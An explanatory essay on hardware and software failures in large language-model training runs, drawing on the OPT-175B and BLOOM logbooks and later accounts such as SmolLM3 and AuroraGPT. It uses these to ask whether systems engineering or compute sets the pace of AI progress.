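# Infrastructure failures in large AI training runs, and whether systems engineering or compute sets the pace

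## How a large training run works and how it breaks

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer system feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this hundreds of thousands of times. The work takes weeks or months on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, and the largest runs now use 100,000 or more. Over that time chips break, cables fail, software bugs appear, and calculations occasionally give wrong results, and many of these faults stop the whole run.

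How much these failures matter bears on an old disagreement over whether computing power or software is the main limit on AI progress. Keeping a training run going is a software problem, and it may be the last area where software limits progress more than computing power does.

### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, and each step begins with a batch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book on training with many GPUs, gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the usual batch size for recent models. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, or about 230,000 steps.

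In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which shows how much the loss would change for a slight increase in each weight. Finally, the optimizer, which is the rule for updating the weights, moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

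Using many chips adds an exchange between the backward pass and the update. Suppose there are N copies of the model, each working on its own share of the batch. Each copy arrives at its own gradient, g₁ to g_N. The chips average these, and in the simplest case every copy then makes the same change:

w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here w stands for the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Since all the copies start from the same weights and apply the same average, they stay identical. Engineers call each copy a data-parallel replica. The averaging is a collective communication, an exchange in which every chip in a group must take part. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of about 100,000 GPUs on which the whole step takes about 20 seconds.

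### Why one fault stops every chip

A big model does not fit on one chip. Hugging Face estimates that training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight itself, its gradient, and two running averages kept by the common Adam optimizer. A model with 405 billion weights needs about 6,480 gigabytes. The H100, for several years Nvidia's standard training chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model needs about 81 chips, not counting memory for the intermediate results used in the backward pass.

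So engineers split each copy of the model across many chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a set of consecutive layers, and tensor parallelism splits the weights within a layer, so chips have to combine partial results after every layer. Data parallelism then repeats this arrangement many times. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces how delays spread through this structure. One slow chip in a tensor group delays its pipeline stage, which delays that copy of the model and, in turn, the exchange of gradients with the other copies.

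The training is synchronous, so every chip must finish each step before any can begin the next. A dead chip is worse than a slow one because its replica, now missing part of a layer, cannot compute a gradient, and the other replicas wait for an average that never arrives. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, note that one failed component can leave thousands of GPUs idle.

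Aljbab and Barrak (2026) tested this in *FailBench* by killing one process in training jobs on eight GPUs. With no recovery mechanism, all six synchronous set-ups halted. Two looser designs kept running. In one, workers send updates to a central server without waiting for each other. In the other, each worker averages its weights only with its neighbours. Eight GPUs is far fewer than a large run uses, but the synchronous jobs halted because their processes wait for each other, and adding chips does not change that.

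After losing a worker, the neighbour-averaging system processed 17.9% more samples per second, but Aljbab and Barrak detected no improvement in how fast the model learned. Lin and colleagues report that looser designs that drop or delay slow workers' updates have not caught on because engineers worry about their effect on the model's accuracy.

The industry instead relies on checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, the optimizer's running averages and anything else needed to resume training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of the systems at TikTok's parent company, describes what happens after a fault. A person or an automated system has to detect the fault and find the machine responsible. The scheduler then supplies a replacement, the software environment restarts, every chip loads its part of the last checkpoint, and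 the run repeats the steps completed since that checkpoint. Common practice is to save every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. With a half-hour interval, a fault at a random moment destroys 15 minutes of work on average, which on 10,000 GPUs is 2,500 GPU-hours. Saving more often reduces this loss but can delay training.

### Kinds of failure

The easiest failure to deal with is a crash, in which a process dies and leaves an error message. On ByteDance's platform, the most common crash was the CUDA error, a fault in the layer through which programs run on Nvidia's chips. Wan and colleagues counted 19,968 CUDA errors in three months, or 36% of all incidents, across 778,135 jobs, most of which were presumably small. Failures with a clear message typically took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine.

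In a hang, the run stops making progress but nothing crashes. The chips wait for a partner in a collective communication, and no error is logged until a timer runs out, which takes 30 or 60 minutes with the usual settings. Engineers at ByteDance took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand. Kokolis and colleagues explain that the chip reporting the timeout may be healthy, while the hang is caused by a process elsewhere that is stuck loading data.

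A straggler still works, but slowly. Lin and colleagues used records of 3,079 ByteDance jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, to simulate how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed. By that comparison, 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than they could have been. The major causes included uneven division of the work and garbage collection, which pauses a program to free unused memory. Faulty servers were not a major cause. One server's pause wastes little time by itself, but the loss multiplies when every other server has to wait for it.

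Silent data corruption (SDC) is worse, because the chip computes a wrong answer without raising an error. In a Meta run with 2 trillion weights, 32 consecutive weights in one part of one layer suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues found the bad server by working out which machine held those weights. They were lucky that the damage was so visible, because a corrupted gradient is normally averaged with all the others and the result goes to every replica.

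A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training error. It may fade within a few steps or ruin the run, and it can happen when every machine is healthy. ByteDance's monitoring system raises an alarm when the loss jumps fivefold. If the hardware is fine, engineers may skip the batch of data that triggered the spike or change a setting such as the learning rate.

Bugs in the training code also cause failures, and these can look like hardware faults. In one month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues recorded 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Defective memory can cause these errors, but 41 of the 62 came from the users' own code, for instance from routines that mishandled texts of varying length.

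These kinds of failure overlap, since some are symptoms and others are causes. For example, a loss that turns into "not a number" could come from bad data, a bug or a faulty chip. Published counts of failures by cause therefore depend partly on how well someone investigated them.

### Goodput, MFU and time between stops

Three measures recur in the published accounts. Goodput is the share of allocated time spent on training steps that are kept. Start-up, loading and repeated work all reduce it, and *ML Goodput measurement*, in the manual for Google's MaxText training library, calls these losses "badput". Some companies report a similar measure called effective training time.

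Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic the model needs per second of training, divided by the chips' theoretical peak. A run that never stops still has a low MFU if its chips spend most of each step waiting for data. Kokolis and colleagues observe that effective training time is often above 80%, whereas Meta's Llama 3 had an MFU of 38–43%.

Mean time between interruptions (MTBI) is the average running time between stops, whatever their cause. Llama 3's training run, on roughly 16,000 GPUs, stopped about once every 2.78 hours. But hours are a poor way to compare runs of different sizes, because a run with more GPUs has more parts that can break. On Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found an average of 47.7 days between failures for jobs on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024. Multiplied by the number of GPUs, those figures are about 9,200 and 8,100 GPU-hours, which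 are nearly the same. Interruptions also include stops that aren't failures. In ByteDance's three-month count, 17% of incidents were engineers deliberately stopping a job to change the code or the data.

A run can do well on one measure and badly on another. Take three invented runs:

| Run | Running time between stops | Cost of each stop | Goodput | MFU | Goodput × MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
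| A | 49 hours | 1 hour down | 98% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 2 hours | 30 minutes down | 80% | 45% | 36% |
| C | 20 hours | 1 hour down, 5 hours of work lost | 71% | 45% | 32% |

Run B stops ten times as often as run C but still has higher goodput, because C saves too rarely and loses a quarter of what it computes. Run A is rarely interrupted, but it gets the least out of its chips because its code is slow. The last column shows the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that ends up in the finished model. None of the three measures alone would have ranked the runs correctly.

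The terms are not fully standardized. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a study of Google's own AI chips by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, defines overall goodput as the product of three ratios: how much of the time a job has all the chips it needs, how much of that time goes into progress that a checkpoint saves, and how close the program comes to its ideal speed. Because the last ratio is similar to MFU, a Google figure of this type would be far lower than an effective training time calculated Meta's way for the same run.

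### What is left of the software objection

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". He estimated the computing needed to match the human retina, scaled it up to the whole brain, and got about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He thought AI researchers had made little progress from 1960 to 1990 because they had only about 1 MIPS to work with. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that machines with the required power would be cheap in the 2020s.

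Not everyone agreed that AI lacked only better hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were sufficient and theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *One Half a Manifesto*, which Edge published in September 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software gets slower and more bloated as chips improve, and that it is brittle and "breaks before it bends". A program that indexed the files on his laptop had once taken an hour. Ten years later, on a far better machine, it took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Lanier also doubted that a neural network could escape these problems simply by growing.

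On that last point he was largely wrong. Neural networks did grow, and they learned to do things that nobody knew how to program. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this change in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. A network's weights replace instructions that a programmer would have written line by line. In a passage that O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) highlighted, he expected many future programmers to collect and clean data instead of maintaining complex software.

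Someone still has to maintain the system that does the training. Two years before Karpathy's essay, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, drew on experience at Google to warn that learned systems commonly bring "massive ongoing maintenance costs". ByteDance's failure-handling controller has about 20,000 lines of code and is one of many components, along with schedulers, compilers, communication libraries and storage. Lanier's point about parts that scale at different rates applies here.

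Learning has replaced much of the logic that people once had to write by hand, so what remains of the software objection is the difficulty of building and running the systems that do the learning. This residual bottleneck claim is much more modest than McCarthy's or Lanier's because it doesn't assume that we lack a theory of intelligence. It applies even though broken hardware starts most of the interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' data, because the training time lost to a broken part depends on how well the system is engineered to detect the failure, replace the part and resume quickly.

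### Four senses of setting the pace

"Engineering sets the pace" could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The claim that systems engineering sets the pace could mean that failures waste a large share of compute. Goodput, the share of time a job spends on effective training, measures this, and the best published figures are high. A Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on effective training, so perfect reliability would have added about 5% at most, far less than a company gains by doubling its chips. However, this figure includes only the losses that remained after engineers had done their work, and doesn't show how large the losses would have been without them.

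Alternatively, failures could limit how large a workable run can be. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that 100,000 GPUs under the usual restart method would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for training. On these numbers, going from 32,000 GPUs to 100,000 triples the hardware but increases useful computation by less than half. If failures kept growing in proportion to the number of GPUs and recovery still took 10 minutes, a run on 180,000 GPUs would make no progress.

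Engineering problems can also cause delays that may not show up in goodput. If a team spends three weeks tracking down a bug before launch, the run starts three weeks late, even though the chips may be busy with other jobs. Engineers at Meta traced 37 stops from numerical faults to just seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to multiple days. More chips would not obviously have shortened the search.

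Whether a company would gain more from one more engineer or one more chip depends on the scale of its training runs. The economist Robin Hanson put an early version of this question to Moravec in March 1998, in an exchange on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He asked why, if computing power drives progress, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. An engineer who raises goodput from 90% to 91% on a run of 10,000 chips adds as much as 111 extra chips would. On 100,000 chips, the same improvement equals 1,111 extra chips. Engineers therefore become more valuable as the number of chips grows, and hiring them could be the better buy even if compute accounts for most of the progress.

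## The OPT-175B logbook and other run diaries of 2021 and 2022

The earliest detailed evidence on how much engineering a large run needs comes from diaries that engineers kept during training. The best known is from Meta, which trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022. Meta wanted to give outside researchers a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. In its announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta promised to release its development notes and the full logbook. A post on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes the logbook as 114 pages on months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

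The run used 992 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. The largest runs now use a hundred times as many chips. Even at that scale, nine people struggled to keep the run going, and they recorded the reasons in the logbook.

### Broken servers

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT*, the paper that accompanied the model, that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 servers in two months. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the servers for faults, removed any that seemed faulty and resumed from the last checkpoint.

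Zhang and colleagues estimated that more than 70 other restarts happened automatically, which is roughly the number of hosts replaced minus the number of manual restarts. This assumes that each restart removed about one host. If engineers sometimes removed several hosts at once, there were fewer automatic restarts than estimated.

The run used 124 servers at a time, assuming the usual eight A100s per server. In two months the team replaced almost that many, although the same server may have been removed and returned more than once.

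### A loss that kept diverging

The team had tried to avoid numerical trouble. They mostly copied GPT-3's settings, and they left out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, partly because some of it had made gradients spike in a test model with 1.3 billion weights. They also changed how the chips averaged gradients. Summing 992 gradients before dividing by 992 can produce a total too large for the number format, while dividing first can produce values too small for it. The software therefore divided by the square root of 992, about 31.5, both before and after summing.

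These precautions mattered because OPT-175B did much of its arithmetic in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504, so even 300 × 300 overflows. Very small gradients round to zero. The usual remedy is dynamic loss scaling. The software multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient equally, then divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights. If a gradient overflows, the software skips the update and lowers the factor. After a long stretch without an overflow, it raises the factor again.

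A scaling factor that keeps falling is a bad sign, because gradients are overflowing however little the software enlarges them. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the loss tended to diverge when this factor crashed to zero and the activations (the values each layer passes to the next) spiked in the final layer. To decide how far back to go, the engineers looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. Going back further gave them a more stable starting point but discarded more finished work.

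The engineers usually lowered the learning rate at the same time. The original plan was to raise the rate to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps and then reduce it gradually to a tenth of that over 300 billion tokens, but they had to adjust it by hand during the run.

Early in training they also tightened gradient clipping, which limits the size of any single update:

g_clipped = g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

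Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length as a vector, and c is the limit. The team lowered c from 1.0 to 0.3, so the software now shrank a gradient of length 3 to a tenth of its size instead of a third.

The engineers also tried replacing AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, with plain gradient descent, the simplest update rule. Learning soon stalled, so they switched back. Resetting the loss-scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not all. Moving to a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's library for training large models, reduced the pressure on the activations and made training faster.

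It's hard to know which of these changes were necessary. The team lowered the learning rate and returned to an earlier checkpoint at the same time, so one of the two might have been enough. They had no second copy of the run on which to test the changes separately.

### How much time OPT-175B lost

Meta's final project update gave the run's total as 4.30 × 10²³ operations. A rough calculation from the size of the model gives a similar figure. Each token takes about two operations per weight in the forward pass, four in the backward pass, and another two if the software recomputes intermediate results to save memory, as is common for models of this size. Eight operations times 175 billion weights times 300 billion tokens is 4.2 × 10²³. The reported total therefore seems to leave out steps that the team ran and then discarded.

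Zhang and colleagues reported a speed of up to 147 trillion operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, the useful work would have taken:

4.30 × 10²³ / (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.95 million seconds ≈ 34.1 days

The run lasted 63 calendar days, counting the first and the last. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has said it lasted 56 days, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Dividing 34.1 days by these two figures gives 54% and 61%. Meta's update mentions 1,024 GPUs instead of 992, which would lower the results to 52% and 59%.

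If the GPUs always ran at their best reported speed, 52–61% of OPT-175B's training time went to steps that were kept. The average speed was probably lower, in which case the same steps took longer and the useful share was higher. At most 39–48% of the time was therefore lost. A later claim that failures took 56% of the time can't be right unless the GPUs ran faster than the reported maximum. Somebody may have confused lost time with useful time, since 56% is near the middle of the 52–61% range.

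Hardware failures probably didn't cause all of the lost time. The run lasted 22 to 29 days longer than the 34 days of useful work. If the roughly 105 hardware restarts had caused the whole delay, each would have taken an average of five to seven hours, which seems long given that most were automatic. Rolling back after divergences must have caused some of the delay, and slow running may have added to it.

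Hardware failures were about as frequent as expected. The run had 105 restarts in 34.1 days of running, or one every 7.8 hours, which is close to Kokolis and colleagues' figure of 7.9 hours for Meta research jobs of about this size. The match is partly luck, because the count of automatic restarts is rough, but it suggests that Meta's hardware in this run was not unusually bad.

### BLOOM-176B

BigScience, an international project organized by Hugging Face, began training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, two months after OPT-175B finished. BLOOM trained on 384 A100 GPUs at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with 32 more in reserve. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, published in July 2022, described the training as "surprisingly smooth".

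One or two GPUs failed each week. The supercomputer's administrators replaced the broken parts while the run continued on spare servers. The run saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of work on average.

BigScience's engineers at first planned to save a checkpoint every 250 steps, according to *tr11 176B ML*, their working notes for the run. This was reasonable while the batches were small and the steps were quick. With full batches a step took about two minutes, so a crash just before a save could destroy eight hours of work. The day after a crash lost a few hours of work, a contributor to the notes suggested saving about every four hours instead. The team eventually saved every 100 steps. Each full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, so they also had to delete old copies more often.

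Software caused some of the longest stops. Several problems, including a bug in the PyTorch training library and a shortage of disk space, halted the run for five to ten hours at a time.

A hang on 18 May 2022 is unusually well recorded. It happened while the run was measuring the model's loss on held-out text, as it had done before. stas00 (2022), in *[valid] deadlock workaround*, described the diagnosis (stas00 is the GitHub name of Stas Bekman, one of the BLOOM engineers). This time, a tool that shows what each process is doing worked on all the servers, and a colleague, Daniel Hesslow, used its output to trace the hang to PyTorch's data-loading code.

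PyTorch can start helper processes to load data in advance, and each helper begins as a copy of its parent. If another thread in the parent holds a lock at that moment, the helper copies the lock as held and may wait forever for it to be released. PyTorch's developers had supposedly fixed such a bug, but Hesslow found that the hang could still occur. The team stopped using helpers for the held-out text but kept two for the training data, because removing them slowed each GPU by 5 trillion operations per second, or about 3%. Bekman had already patched the live run when he posted the change on 18 May, and the team merged a tidier version into the shared code 13 days later.

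A failure count would have recorded one hang. The diary also shows that the hang had happened before, that the first attempt to diagnose it lacked the necessary information, and that the obvious fix would have slowed training.

However, a diary can record a successful fix without explaining it. Before the launch, BLOOM's software hung under certain conditions on 40 or more servers. The engineers prevented this by making the program wait for each GPU operation to finish before starting the next. They expected the change to slow training a lot, but it had little or no effect on speed. In their notes they still called the fault "some complex hanging problem", which suggests that they never found the cause.

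### How much time BLOOM lost

The working notes also make it possible to estimate BLOOM's lost time. The run started on 11 March 2022 and finished its first pass through the data on 28 June, 109 days later. By then the model had processed 158,692,272 text samples, each 2,048 tokens long, and was going through 19.561 samples per second. At that speed throughout, the work would have taken:

158,692,272 / 19.561 ≈ 8.11 million seconds ≈ 93.9 days

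That is 86% of the 109 days, but the true share depends on how the speed varied. The first 9.8 million samples ran in smaller batches, which left parts of the pipeline idle, and the GPUs began at about half their later speed. If they had stayed at half speed throughout that phase, the useful work would have taken about 100 days, or 92% of the total. GENCI, the French agency that provided the computing time, gives a sustained speed about 4% higher than the one in the notes, which would lower the share to 83%.

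GENCI also counted 1,082,990 hours of computation. That equals 117.5 days on 384 GPUs, but the run had used all 384 for less time than that when BigScience halved the number on 4 July. The count presumably includes spare GPUs or later work, so it does not give the running time directly.

GPU failures account for only a little of the lost time. One or two failures a week for 109 days, at an hour and a half each, add up to one or two days. Several longer stops of five to ten hours might add another two days.

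| | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 November 2021 | 11 March 2022 |
| A100 GPUs | 992 | 384 |
| Number format | FP16 | BF16 |
| Tokens per full batch | 2 million | 4.2 million |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |
| Hardware trouble | about 105 restarts in two months | 1–2 GPU failures a week |
| Estimated share of time on kept steps | 52–61%, probably more | 83–92% |

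If OPT-175B had spent 86% of its time on useful steps instead of, say, 57%, the gain would have been the same as adding about 500 GPUs to its 992. Not all of the difference came from engineering, because OPT-175B used more than twice as many GPUs and so would have had more than twice as many failures even on equally reliable machines.

### Did BLOOM have frequent loss spikes?

BLOOM's training very probably did not have the "frequent loss spikes" that June 2026 lecture slides on sam.onl (2026) list among its problems. Bekman, who worked on the run, later wrote an open handbook called *ML Engineering*, whose 2024 web edition also credits Sam Foreman. Its chapter on reading loss curves, *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, describes BLOOM as "an almost perfect training", with a single spike from which the model recovered in 200 steps. A companion chapter, *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding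 Instabilities*, states that the run had no stability issues. The engineers' account from July 2022 is also consistent with a smooth loss curve.

The mistake may come from BigScience's earlier experiments. A trial model with 13 billion weights had many loss spikes, some huge, but always recovered quickly. The team then spent several months trying many remedies on a model with 104 billion weights, but its loss kept diverging. Sometimes training progressed a little after a restart before diverging again.

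The engineers made several changes before training BLOOM, including replacing FP16 with BF16. Both formats use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. It can represent values up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so overflow almost disappears. Each number is less exact, but training tolerates small errors because later steps can correct them. The optimizer also kept a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights.

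The BLOOM team also cleaned the data much more thoroughly. They added a normalization step directly after the model's first layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, to keep those numbers in a steady range. The default standard deviation of 0.02 for the initial random weights had prevented the 104-billion-weight model from getting past its first few thousand steps, so for BLOOM they reduced it to √(1 / (3 × 14,336)) ≈ 0.0048, where 14,336 is the width of the model's layers.

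Bekman thought the number format and the dirty data had been the two main obstacles. That's plausible, but the team made all these changes for the same run, so BLOOM's success doesn't show how much each one helped. Comparing BLOOM with OPT-175B doesn't settle this either, because BLOOM also had half the maximum learning rate and batches twice as large, both of which tend to make training steadier. BF16 would have avoided the collapsing loss-scaling factor that Meta's engineers faced, but it might not have stopped the activations from growing.

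BLOOM's high share of useful time also excludes the failed months on the smaller model and the two months before the launch, which the engineers described as the most difficult part of the project. They got access to the A100s only at the last moment and had to debug a newly written BF16 optimizer as their limited allocation of computing time approached. Some faults appeared only when they used all 48 servers, so smaller tests could not have revealed them. Meta's team lost GPU time because it did much of its troubleshooting during the run, while BigScience did more beforehand, over months of engineers' work.

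### The people on call

Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to BLOOM, and engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia helped with the training software. Once the run started, one person could usually monitor it. The team had members in Europe and on the west coast of Canada, so on weekdays somebody was normally awake without anyone working a night shift. Someone still had to check on the run at weekends.

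Even stopping the run required a workaround. Slurm, the program that assigned jobs to the supercomputer, let only the person who had started a job stop it, so nobody else on the team could intervene if that person was asleep. The engineers therefore made the training program check for a particular file before every step, and save a checkpoint and exit if the file was there. Anyone on the team could create the file. They reported that this solved the problem about 90% of the time.

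Details like this bear on whether engineering limits progress, because goodput doesn't measure how many people it takes to keep a run going. OPT-175B and BLOOM needed small teams, but the members had rare skills and could call on the developers of the software they used. A group without those contacts might have taken much longer to solve the same problems.

### Which runs left a diary

GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion weights from a group at Tsinghua University, is the other well-known run of 2022 with a public log. According to the slides on sam.onl, its loss spikes were "increasingly frequent" and the run recovered from only some. If that's right, GLM-130B had more in common with OPT-175B than with BLOOM, although the same slides are unreliable about BLOOM.

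Very few teams have published anything similar. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists six public logbooks from 2021 to 2023: BigScience's early experiments, BLOOM, OPT-175B, GLM-130B, Hugging Face's image-and-text model IDEFICS-80B, and a section of the paper on BloombergGPT, a model for finance. Five of them document runs that produced a finished model. The exception is BigScience's failed experiments, which became public because the whole project worked in the open. A company that abandons a run has little reason to publish its logbook, so the list probably makes large training runs look more successful than they were.

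Six diaries are also too few to establish a normal failure rate. OPT-175B had one hardware restart for about every 14,000 GPU-hours, including the time when training was stopped. BLOOM had one GPU failure for every 32,000 to 65,000 GPU-hours. Some of that gap may reflect what the two teams counted, since a server can fail without a broken GPU. The rest could come from the machines, the cooling, the network or chance, and telling which would require records from many more runs.

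## Software bugs and debugging in accounts published since 2024

The OPT-175B and BLOOM diaries are mostly about broken servers and diverging losses. Accounts of training runs published since 2024 give more space to software bugs on working hardware. Some of these bugs crashed or slowed the run. Others let it continue for trillions of tokens with every chip busy and no errors logged.

### A rare crash in GPT-4.5

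In April 2025, OpenAI published a recorded conversation with people who had trained GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Deciphr AI's machine-generated notes, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, and supercomputing specialist Glenn K. Lockwood's web page of notes, *GPT-4.5*, both quote the conversation at length.

During one OpenAI training run, engineers faced several problems with apparently different symptoms. One was a crash that happened once every hundred steps, or even every thousand, which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, called "very easy to dismiss". The team voted on the likely cause, and the correct one, a bug in PyTorch's routine for adding up numbers, got the fewest votes. OpenAI mostly ran custom GPU programs and used PyTorch's own operations only in unusual cases. An engineer reading the code noticed that the run was using a code path that most PyTorch users probably never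 reach. Fixing the bug cleared up all the remaining symptoms.

A crash this rare can look like the result of a faulty chip. OpenAI's team ranked the actual cause as the least likely, even though OpenAI had built monitoring tools to distinguish hardware faults from bugs in its own code.

Bronson (2026), in *Core dump epidemiology*, described crashes at OpenAI in a service that finds data for its models while they answer questions, not in a training run. Engineers spent weeks on the crashes, and every explanation had strong evidence against it, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Fixes 18-Year-Old GNU libunwind Bug by Treating Crash Debugging Like Epidemiology* (2026). They had assumed that a single bug caused all the crashes, but there were two.

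### SmolLM3's false start

The most complete recent account is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which covers the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs.

Training slowed sharply within hours of launch. The engineers suspected the hardware, and their monitoring pointed to slow disk reads. The 24-terabyte dataset shared a network storage system with other teams' files, and the system moved parts of the dataset to slower storage as it filled up. The engineers copied the data onto disks inside each server. Copying the dataset to a replacement server took an hour and a half, so they kept a spare server with the data already loaded.

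Training speed still dropped repeatedly. The engineers again suspected hardware, until they reproduced the drops on a single server, whichever one they chose. The run now differed from their earlier tests only in its planned length. When they planned 32,000 steps instead of about 3 million, the drops became much smaller. The data loader was building an index that grew with the number of steps and used up shared memory. The engineers switched to the loader from their previous model instead of repairing this one.

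The new loader made the loss noisier because it read each document's passages in order, so one long file of bad code could fill a whole batch. The engineers shuffled the passages in about an hour and relaunched.

Everything then looked normal for two days. After about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring lower on benchmarks than SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-weight model, had at the same stage. The loss was falling and the scores were rising, but too slowly. The team had already tested its changes to the architecture and data, so it turned to the training software. SmolLM3 used tensor parallelism to split each layer across two GPUs, whereas SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without the split, and the split version was consistently worse.

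SmolLM3 was performing like its smaller predecessor, and the cause was a random seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random numbers. The two GPUs that split each layer used the same seed, so they filled their halves with the same starting weights. Units that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights also get identical gradients. In the simplest case they never become different, and the layer acts as though it were half as wide, which may be why the model performed like a smaller one. The fix was to add each GPU's number to the seed.

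Hugging Face found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the low scores, then restarted from the beginning. The restart discarded training on a trillion tokens, which had taken 2.2 days, or about 20,000 GPU-hours, at about 13,750 tokens per second per GPU. Earlier tests on 3-billion-parameter models had missed the bug because they all used tensor parallelism, so both sides of every comparison had the same fault.

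### Models that improve despite a bug

A falling loss shows that a model is learning something, but not that the program is correct. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from AuroraGPT, a family of models that Argonne National Laboratory trains on its Aurora supercomputer. The slides misdescribe BLOOM's loss, but AuroraGPT is the presenters' own project. One model's loss looked reasonable for more than 17,000 steps, while its score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, stayed at about 27%, close to what guessing would give.

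AuroraGPT's software kept the weights only in BF16, without the 32-bit copy that BLOOM's optimizer had used. The weights in the model's normalization layers started at 1, and BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. A typical update was 0.000016, so rounding erased every update, and at step 17,400 all of these weights were still exactly 1.

Foreman and colleagues thought the model's other weights had trained normally because they were smaller, typically around 0.02, where BF16 numbers are closer together. This seems too optimistic. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, and an update must be at least half that gap to change a weight. An update of 0.000016 would change only weights smaller than about 0.008, which are about 30% of the total if the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02. Most of the model was probably stuck at first, which would explain the flat test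 scores better than frozen normalization layers alone.

The team switched to 32-bit weights. A 20-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Easy then rose from 27% to 44% in 800 steps, whereas the faulty version had made no progress in 2,500. The new run also used twice as many servers, so the switch may not explain all of the improvement.

Another AuroraGPT bug made the reported loss wrong but left the gradients correct. An untrained model gives each possible token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens its loss should start near ln(256,128) ≈ 12.45. After an update to the training software, it started at 1.07. The software was dividing by 12 without first adding up the losses from 12 groups of chips. The loss curve still had a plausible shape at one-twelfth of its true height, and the engineers noticed the error only because they had an earlier run to compare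 it with.

Marin, an open project that publishes its code, data and mistakes, lost more work to a bad shuffle of its training data. According to its retrospective on the 32-billion-parameter model, Marin lowered the learning rate and added better data during a final phase of 32,000 steps. Near the end, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. This suggested that the data had changed and the model was fine, although nobody had changed the data.

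The shuffle worked by a simple formula. To find the training example at position x, it computed

p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

where N is the number of examples. If a and N have no common factor, this uses every example exactly once. But if a is small, it goes through the data almost in order. With a = 3 and a million examples, the first third of training would use every third example from the beginning of the dataset to the end, so similar documents would stay close together.

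Another fault in the same phase left the model about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The training data contained the test questions. The team had already changed its software to remove them, but the cluster was still using an older saved copy. Such contamination normally raises a score, but the leaked questions lacked the special calculation marks in the standard test, and the model had apparently learned to assign those marks a very low probability.

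Marin discarded the whole phase, 1.07 trillion tokens, and repeated it with a better shuffle and different math data. Measured by weights times tokens, the discarded work was about two-thirds of the whole OPT-175B run. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and a programming score from 29.3% to 42.7%. The team also added Python code partway through, so these gains don't show how much harm the original shuffle had done.

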